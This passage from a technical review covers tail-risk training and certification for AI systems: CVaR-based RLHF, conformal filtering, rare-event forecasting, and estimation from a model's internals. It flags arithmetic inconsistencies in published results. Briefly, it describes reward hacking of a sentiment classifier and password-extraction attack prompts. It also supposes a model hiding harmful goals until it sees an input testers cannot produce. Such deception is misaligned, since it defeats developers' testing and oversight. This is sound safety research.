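| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at α = 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Risk-averse RLHF, trained at α = 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 10.5% | 8.6% |
| Risk-averse RLHF, separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 10.4% | 7.9% |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 10.5% | 8.3% |

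The single risk-conditioned model nearly matched the separately trained ones. Training at α = 90% is close to ordinary RLHF, and the score of the worst 80% of responses is the closest measure in the table to an average, so a small α appears to have protected the tail without lowering the average. On movie reviews, however, training at 10% rather than 90% raised the score of the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered that of the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79.

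In another test, Liu and colleagues varied the α they gave the model but always measured the worst 20% of responses. Raising α from 16% to 46% lowered harmlessness from 8.55 to 6.12 and raised toxicity from 10.5% to 15.6%, so α controls how cautious the model is.

### Problems with the published figures

Some of these results cannot be right as published. The review score is a probability, so no response can score above 1. For the model trained at α = 90%, the worst 60% of responses average 0.69 and the worst 80% average 0.89. The responses between those two points would then have to average

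(0.8 × 0.89 − 0.6 × 0.69)/0.2 = 1.49

The same model's toxicity on web text is 19.1% for the worst 40% of responses and 12.1% for the worst 60%, which implies about −2% for the responses in between.

The results for larger models raise another doubt. Liu and colleagues also tested Pythia-2.8B, which is about 40 times as large as Pythia-70M. For the unmodified model, the model with α in its prompt and the five models trained at a fixed α, all 84 figures exceed those for Pythia-70M by a constant for each task: 0.05 for harmlessness, 0.01 for reviews and 0.005 for toxicity. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the 20 harmlessness figures for the fixed-α models are all 0.11 or 0.12 above those for Pythia-70M. Separate training runs on such different models would almost never give such regular gaps. These results therefore add little support, and the comparisons need independent replication, which the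 published code should make possible.

Even if the figures are accurate, they concern fairly common failures, because the smallest α in training was 10%. A harmful response that occurs once in 10,000 draws would appear in only about one in 300 sets of 32 responses. Liu and colleagues' bounds on the error in the threshold's gradient grow in proportion to 1/α², so lowering α from 10% to 1% makes the bound on its mean squared error 100 times as large.

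### CVaR per prompt and CVaR over all responses

Risk-conditioned training computes a CVaR for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so it protects against the worst responses to each prompt. Risk-averse RLHF protects against the worst responses overall, because it ranks responses to different prompts together.

Suppose a harmful response has a loss of 100 and every other response a loss of 0. In one model, all the harm comes from one prompt in 1,000, which gets a harmful response every time. In another, every prompt gets a harmful response once in 1,000 draws. Both produce the same number of harmful responses. In terms of losses, so that lower is better, the possible objectives at α = 1% are:

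| | One dangerous prompt in 1,000 | A rare bad response to every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR per prompt, then averaged | 0.1 | 10 |
| CVaR over all responses | 10 | 10 |
| Average loss per prompt, then CVaR over prompts | 10 | 0.1 |

With CVaR per prompt, the dangerous prompt has a CVaR of 100, but averaging it with 999 prompts whose CVaR is zero gives only 0.1. The objective then protects no better than the plain average. This is a serious gap for a developer who mainly fears that an unusual request, such as one for help with a weapon, will reliably get a dangerous answer.

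The averaged per-prompt CVaR cannot exceed the CVaR over all responses, because its threshold is optimized separately for each prompt. In the reweighting view, the adversary can make bad responses to a prompt up to 1/α times as likely but cannot change how often each prompt occurs. The per-prompt objective therefore accounts for unlucky sampling of responses, but not for a change in users that makes dangerous prompts more common.

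Ranking all responses together can fill the tail with responses to prompts that score low whatever the model writes, because the prompts are hostile or because the reward model penalizes their subject. These can crowd out worse responses to other prompts. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids this. A developer could keep that comparison and take a second CVaR over prompts instead of an average, so that a rare dangerous prompt gets more weight.

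Liu and colleagues describe risk-averse RLHF as if it also maximized CVaR for each prompt, and they score it on that measure. But the published algorithm for risk-averse RLHF ranks a whole batch of different prompts, so the comparison partly tests it on something it was not designed to improve.

### Errors in the reward model

A reward model's errors collect in the tail of a language model's responses, much as wrong labels collect in the tail of a classifier's training data. Suppose one response in 1,000 is harmful, and the reward model gives a very low score to 90% of harmful responses and, by mistake, to 2% of harmless ones. Only about 4% of the low-scoring responses are then harmful. If the tail consists of these low-scoring responses, about 96% of its weight goes to avoiding harmless responses, which the language model might do by refusing to discuss medicines at all. The 10% of harmful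 responses that the reward model misses never enter the tail.

Training can also exploit such errors in the other direction, producing poor responses that score well. One prompt in the review task calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after mentioning the acting. The risk-averse model of Chaudhary and colleagues continued it with enthusiastic praise for the acting and the story. The resulting review contradicts itself, but the sentiment classifier gave the continuation 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the RLHF model's. The same classifiers supplied the rewards in training and the scores in the final test, so the test could not detect this kind of exploitation.

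Liu and colleagues also had a different judge, the language model Gemma 4 31B, rate the safety of the responses. On the requests that invite harm, it preferred the separately trained models to the risk-conditioned one in 52% to 56% of comparisons, consistent with the small differences in the main results. It almost never preferred the unmodified model. This makes it less likely that the gains over the unmodified model exist only in the original reward model's scores, but two automatic judges can miss the same problems. Liu and colleagues suggest having people score several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, which nobody had done for these models.

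### Limits on expected harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trains separate models to score helpfulness and harm, then maximizes helpfulness while keeping the expected harm score below a limit. Chaudhary and colleagues object that good responses can offset bad ones in the average, and that the method needs two learned models instead of one.

Harmless responses offset harmful ones most when their harm scores are negative. If 99 responses score −1 and one scores 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. The CVaR at α = 5% is (50 − 4 × 1)/5 = 9.2, which exceeds that limit. Part of the problem is the scale. If every harmless response scored zero, the average would be 0.5, because especially harmless responses could no longer make up for the harmful one.

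With separate scores for harm and helpfulness, a developer could also limit the CVaR of harm while maximizing average helpfulness, so that risk aversion applies only to harm. Risk-averse RLHF uses a single reward for overall quality, so its tail training works on all the lowest-scoring responses, which may be rude, confused or merely useless.

### Crashes and uncertainty in a driving robot

A robot that learns by trial and error can do damage before training ends. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast over rough ground, where the best speed is close to the speed at which the car rolls over. The method combines CVaR with an estimate of what the car has not yet learned.

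A standard agent of this kind uses a critic, a neural network that predicts the average future reward of each action. RACER's critics instead predict the whole distribution of rewards, divided into bins, so they can represent a small chance of a crash. Two distributions with the same mean and variance can have different CVaRs. If an action earns 100 with probability 95% and 0 with probability 5%, its CVaR at α = 5% is 0, while a normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a CVaR of about 50.

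RACER trains several critics independently and pools their predictions before taking the CVaR. If one critic predicts a reward of 10 and another predicts 0, both with certainty, their separate CVaRs at α = 50% average 5, but the CVaR of the pooled prediction is 0. The critics' predictions tend to differ in situations that are rare in their training data, so maximizing the pooled CVaR steers the car away from unfamiliar actions as well as from actions they predict to be dangerous. The method also restricts the car to cautious actions at first and widens the limits only when the critics predict that actions near them are safe.

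By the end of training, the car reached speeds more than 10% higher than with earlier methods. It had fewer than half as many failures during training and almost never failed at high speed. The car that trained more cautiously also performed better afterwards, probably because each crash interrupts learning. Stachowicz and Levine removed parts of the method one at a time and report that each part helped reduce failures, so CVaR alone does not explain the whole improvement.

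These results bear on the dispute over whether to raise the penalty for a catastrophe or use a tail objective. Stachowicz and Levine accept that a higher crash penalty can make an agent avoid known random risks, but argue that uncertainty about the predictions themselves requires a risk measure. Their claim is too strong for crashes. If one critic in ten predicts that an action is certain to cause a crash, the average predicted chance of a crash is 10%, and a high enough penalty will rule the action out. However, a crash penalty has no effect when the critics' reward predictions differ but none predicts a crash, while CVaR still favors caution.

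The car still learned about crashes partly by crashing. That is acceptable for a small model car, but a full-sized car would need to get most of that experience in simulation.

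## Estimating and certifying the tail after training

A low tail loss in training is weak evidence of a low tail loss in use, because a large network can memorize its training cases. The guarantees for subgroups and severe losses depend on the CVaR of the whole population. To bound it, a developer has to freeze the finished system and test it on cases that were not used to build it.

### No failures in n tests

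Suppose a system fails on each case with probability p. The chance that n independent tests contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 10,000 tests and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300 failures in a million uses. One failure in n tests raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

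If the largest possible loss is known, a bound on the rate of catastrophic errors also bounds CVaR. System B never makes a catastrophic error, but a tester who has seen 10,000 cases without one knows only that the rate is at most 0.03%. At α = 1%, with minor errors filling the rest of the tail, B's CVaR could be as high as 1 + 0.0003 × 999/0.01, or about 31. That is nearly three times A's true CVaR of 10.99. Showing that B's CVaR is below A's takes about 30,000 tests without a catastrophic error.

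The limit assumes that the tests are independent draws from the same mix of cases as real use, and that the tester recognizes every failure. If the tester misses half of all failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If a developer tests ten systems and releases one with a clean record, the limit must rise from 3/n to 5.3/n to keep 95% confidence.

### Filtering a language model's outputs

Conformal methods go beyond testing a fixed system. They adjust a setting, such as the strictness of a filter, until the system meets a chosen limit on a calibration set, which is data kept apart from training. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply this to harmful text. People's ratings define the harm, but people can't rate every output in use, so the filter relies on an automatic scorer:

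1. Draw n prompts and have the language model write a set of candidate responses to each.
2. Have people and the automatic scorer rate every candidate.
3. For each possible cutoff, keep the candidates whose machine score is below it, and record the worst human score among them. If no candidate passes, the model declines to answer and the score is zero.
4. Compute the CVaR of these worst scores over the n prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
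5. Choose the highest cutoff for which this upper limit, there and at every lower cutoff, stays within the target.

In use, the model generates responses until one has a machine score below the cutoff. Raising the cutoff can only add candidates, so the worst human score among them never falls. The method depends on this property but needs no assumption about the language model or the quality of the scorer. A poor scorer makes the filter reject more harmless responses, but the limit on human-rated harm still holds. The prompts must be independent draws from the population the model will serve, and the ratings must have a known maximum.

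For 95% confidence, the main version uses the upper limit

measured CVaR + 1.645 × s/(α√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the scores after raising every score below VaR to VaR. The paper's introduction promises finite-sample guarantees, but the theorem for this version holds only as n grows without limit, and the difference matters for rare catastrophes. Suppose the worst scores were distributed like System A's losses. In a sample of 10,000 with no catastrophe, the whole 1% tail would score 1, s would be zero, and the upper limit would be 1, although the true CVaR is 10.99. This would happen in 37% of samples instead of the intended 5%. A's tied losses break the theorem's continuity assumption, but spreading them out slightly would hardly change the result.

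Chen and colleagues also give two versions that are valid for any sample size. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the frequencies in a sample can be from the true ones. With 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, that limit is 1.36 percentage points, so the resulting bound must treat the top 1.36% of prompts as having the maximum score. At α = 1%, this covers the entire tail, and the bound is useless until there are more than about 18,000 prompts. The other version uses Berk–Jones statistics and is tighter at the extremes.

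Chen and colleagues tested all three versions on Llama 2 7B with 10,000 prompts, using 60% for calibration and the rest for testing. They set α to 50%, 25% and 10%, with targets from 0.15 to 0.35 on a toxicity scale. All three kept the average CVaR on the test prompts within the target. The main version was the least conservative and needed the fewest attempts per accepted response. The number of attempts fell as the machine scores agreed better with the "human" ones.

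However, the "human" scores came from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, rather than from people, and the machine scores came from copies of Detoxify retrained on biased data. Real raters could have to score 192,000 responses (6,000 calibration prompts with up to 32 candidates each), and the number of ratings would be several times higher if each response needed several raters.

### Bringing the certificate into training

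A strict filter can make a model much less useful. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, therefore train the model with the calibration step in place, so that it learns to perform well under the limit. Their calibration accepts a setting if

[v(L_max) + v(L₁) + … + v(Lₙ)]/(n + 1) ≤ limit, where v(L) = t + (1/α) × max(L − t, 0)

Here L₁ to Lₙ are the calibration losses at that setting and L_max is the largest possible loss. The average of v is the threshold formula for CVaR, which is at least the true CVaR for any threshold t. The extra term accounts for the next case by assigning it the largest possible loss. The developer has to choose t without looking at the calibration data.

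Suppose the setting only switches System B on or off, and 10,000 calibration cases contain no catastrophe. With t = 1 and α = 1%, the left side is 1 + 999/(0.01 × 10,001), or about 10.99, compared with the zero-failure limit of about 31. The lower figure has a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A system that averages three catastrophes per 10,000 cases has a CVaR of about 31, but would still pass by luck 5% of the time.

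During training, the developer splits each batch in two, using one half to select the setting and the other to measure the model's average performance at that setting. The gradient includes the effect of the model's parameters on the setting. After training, the developer calibrates again on fresh data, and only this calibration provides a guarantee.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on two problems, with ten random splits of the data for each. In the first, a network marked polyps in colonoscopy images. They set a limit of 1%, 5% or 10% on the expected share of polyp pixels the network missed, so this experiment controlled an average rather than CVaR. With calibration alone, the false positive rate reached 80% at the 1% limit. Conformal risk training cut false positives by 23% to 42% on average while keeping the missed share within the limit.

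In the second problem, the controlled risk was CVaR. A network predicted electricity prices for a battery operator, who wanted high profits but limited losses on the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of days. Conformal risk training improved the average score, which combined profit with battery health and spare capacity, by 7.2% to 22.6% compared with calibration alone. Training on that score first and calibrating afterwards brought no improvement.

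The battery guarantee has two weak points. Yeh and colleagues set the largest possible loss at 100 because no loss in their training and validation data exceeded it, but a price spike could cause a larger one. The method also assumes that calibration days and future days are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and this is doubtful for a market that changes over time. In general, the method also requires each loss to move in only one direction as the setting rises.

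### Extrapolating from the worst scores

Both approaches need roughly as many tests as the failure is rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to reach further by using how close each test came to failing. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model gives a particular harmful response, which can be tiny but not zero. Each probability becomes a score:

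score = −log(−log p)

One way to estimate the tail is to take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set, plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high, and fit a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that one query in a million would exceed. Extreme value theory supports the straight line for a broad class of distributions, but not for all.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a harmful-response probability of at least 0.06%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1.1%. The corresponding scores are −2 and −1.5, so each tenfold step in rarity adds 0.5:

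| Share of queries | Score | Probability of the harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 1 million (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

An evaluation with 1,000 queries might produce no harmful responses, even though the worst query in a million is forecast to produce them more than a third of the time. Even if the line used for the forecast is exactly right, the worst of a million queries has a 63% chance of exceeding the forecast, which is therefore not an upper limit.

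Jones and colleagues warn that the evaluation set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. In that case, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) find in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a forecast based on ten scores, for a deployment 100 times the size of the evaluation, is too high on average, which is safer than being too low. Tails that fall faster than an exponential increase this overestimate, while heavier tails partly offset it.

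The forecast is too low if a rare kind of query is much more harmful than the rest and the evaluation set contains no queries of that kind, because the line then describes only the milder failures. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's examples, the forecast failure probability for the worst query was about 35%, but the actual probability was about 93%.

### Training a model to have predictable failures

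Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its failures follow the line. At each training step, they randomly split a pool of tasks into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, fit the line to the first, and forecast the highest scores in the second. They add a weighted sum of the squared forecast errors, which they call the forecastability loss, to the training loss.

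Used alone, this loss can make a model predictable by making it worse. In a demonstration with the same kind of task as above, the forecast and the actual failure probability were both about 98% after training. In the main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block every update that would reduce the error by raising a task's risk. They also penalize changes to the model's ordinary behavior.

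They tested the method on two small tasks. In a password game, the language model Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a one-word password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text optimized to extract it. In a navigation task, an agent had to cross an 8 × 8 grid, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. An evaluation set usually contained none of these rare cases, and a simulated deployment contained about three. The next table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning that aims to reduce failures. The first two rows give the factor by which the squared error of the worst-case forecast fell.

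| | Password game: ordinary fine-tuning | Password game: forecastability | Grid: ordinary fine-tuning | Grid: forecastability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | under 20 | about 60 | 15 | 14 |
| Forecast error, after a further correction | under 20 | about 75 | 26 | 52 |
| Worst case | leak probability down about 40 orders of magnitude | about the same | regret cut to 1/2.6 | regret cut to 1/3.5 |

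Regret is the reward the agent lost by not acting optimally. In the password game, forecastability training also changed the model's behavior on ordinary chat less than a hundredth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. A trial with the larger Qwen3-8B showed a smaller effect in the same direction, but it had only three runs.

These results don't show that the method protects against unknown kinds of failure. The test passwords and grids were new, but the training pools contained the same kinds of attack and trap. A developer who has examples of a rare failure can train against it directly, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced the worst leaks as well as the method did. The simulated deployments were also only about 20 times as large as the evaluation sets.

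### Estimating from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) explains why sampling isn't enough. If a behavior is much rarer than 1 in n, a sample of n almost always contains no examples of it, so a sample of that size can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

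A network's internal activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, may contain more information. In its basic method, Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the inputs by a simple distribution, such as a multivariate normal, and approximates how each layer transforms it. The distribution after the last layer gives the estimated probability of catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is independently active 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

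The independence assumption is also the main weakness. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the next computes it again and checks that the two match. They always match, but a method that doesn't track how the first answer was computed treats them as two independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match. ARC considers this layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed and reported in 2024 that it had not outperformed importance sampling. The whole approach also needs an automatic detector of catastrophic outputs, which nobody yet knows how to build.

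Later tests replaced catastrophes with a harmless event, in which a small language model ranks a particular token highest. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used models with one, two and four layers and tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. It computed reference values from more than four billion random inputs per distribution. Importance sampling over inputs often found no examples of the rarest events and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's activation-based method splits each activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. It avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

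Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. It starts from simulated activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If it keeps half each round, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ takes about 30 rounds. Its estimates were less biased than the older method's but more scattered. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method scored better on two of the three models and tied on the other. The older method scored better when underestimates counted much more, because it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu don't offer their estimates as certificates, partly because there may be no real text that produces the simulated activations.

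The Alignment Research Center has since moved to a simpler problem. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method for making estimates about basic networks with random, untrained weights without running them. Using about as much computation as N random samples require, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. It doesn't yet work for trained networks, where the deviations it ignores can become important.

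### Failures missing from the test set

| Method | What it assumes | How rare an event it reaches | When deployment contains an untested kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure limit | Independent tests from the deployment mix, and every failure recognized | About 3 in n | The limit no longer applies |
| Conformal control | Calibration data like future data, a known maximum loss, and losses that move one way with the setting | Worst 1% to 50% in the experiments | The limit no longer applies, though a filter may still catch some failures |
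| Extreme value forecast | A straight-line tail that the ten highest scores represent | 20 to 100 times beyond the evaluation set in published tests | The forecast can be far too low, with no warning |
| Estimate from internals | Access to the model, a failure detector, and accurate approximations of its activations | 10⁻⁹, in very small language models | It may detect the failure if the chosen inputs include it with some probability |

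A rare kind of failure is a different problem from one that the tests could never contain. Suppose a dangerous type of request makes up one case in 10,000, both in testing and in use. A test set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such requests, but the zero-failure limit of 3 in 10,000 already accounts for that. An extreme value forecast doesn't, because it assumes that unobserved failures lie on the same line as the observed ones.

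If the testers used only English prompts and the dangerous requests are in another language, passing any number of tests puts no upper limit on the risk. If the mix of inputs changes only to a limited extent, a developer can take the upper limit on the failure rate from tests with no failures and multiply it by the largest factor by which any input could become more common. With 10,000 tests, no failures and a factor of 100, the failure rate could be as high as 3%.

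Estimates based on a model's internals could cover more cases, because an analyst can choose a broad distribution of inputs without having to generate one that makes the model fail. But the estimate still depends on which distribution the analyst chooses. ARC acknowledges that a model concealing harmful goals might act on them only when it sees an input its testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet.
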